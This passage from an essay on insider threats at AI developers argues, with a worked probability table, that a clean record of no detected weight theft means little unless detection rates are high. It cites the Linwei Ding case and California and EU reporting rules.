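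The figures also don't show what the new staff do. Huxiu reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers on 1 October after a leak investigation. The researchers denied leaking, and OpenAI said it dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. An assessor should ask how the security team divides its time between finding press leaks and finding spies. It would also help to know how many permissions the team removed last year and whether it now detects simulated thefts sooner.

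### Why a clean record is weak evidence

A company that has never caught an insider may still have one. At the end of November 2023, Google had not yet caught Linwei Ding, who had begun uploading its files 18 months earlier.

A clean record is stronger evidence that no insider has acted if the company is likely to catch those who do. If one insider acts each year and each has a 30% chance of being caught, the chance that the company catches no one in three years is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. The table gives the same calculation for other detection rates. Its last column assumes that the assessor initially thought it equally likely that one insider acts every year and that none ever does.

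| Chance of catching each insider | Chance of three clean years if one acts each year | Chance, after three clean years, that insiders are active |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 46% |
| 30% | 34% | 26% |
| 60% | 6% | 6% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Three years without a detected theft are very weak evidence that none occurred if the developer detects 5% of thefts, but nearly conclusive if it detects 90%. In either case, the most recent months count for less, because a theft may take a year or more to discover.

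Outsiders learn little from a developer's clean public record, because it may catch an insider and say nothing. California's law requires developers to report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The EU code asks signatories to report serious breaches, including the copying of weights, within five days, but the reports go to the European AI Office, not the public.

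A developer that wants credit for its record should publish the share of test thefts its staff caught over the same period, or at least give that figure to its regulator.
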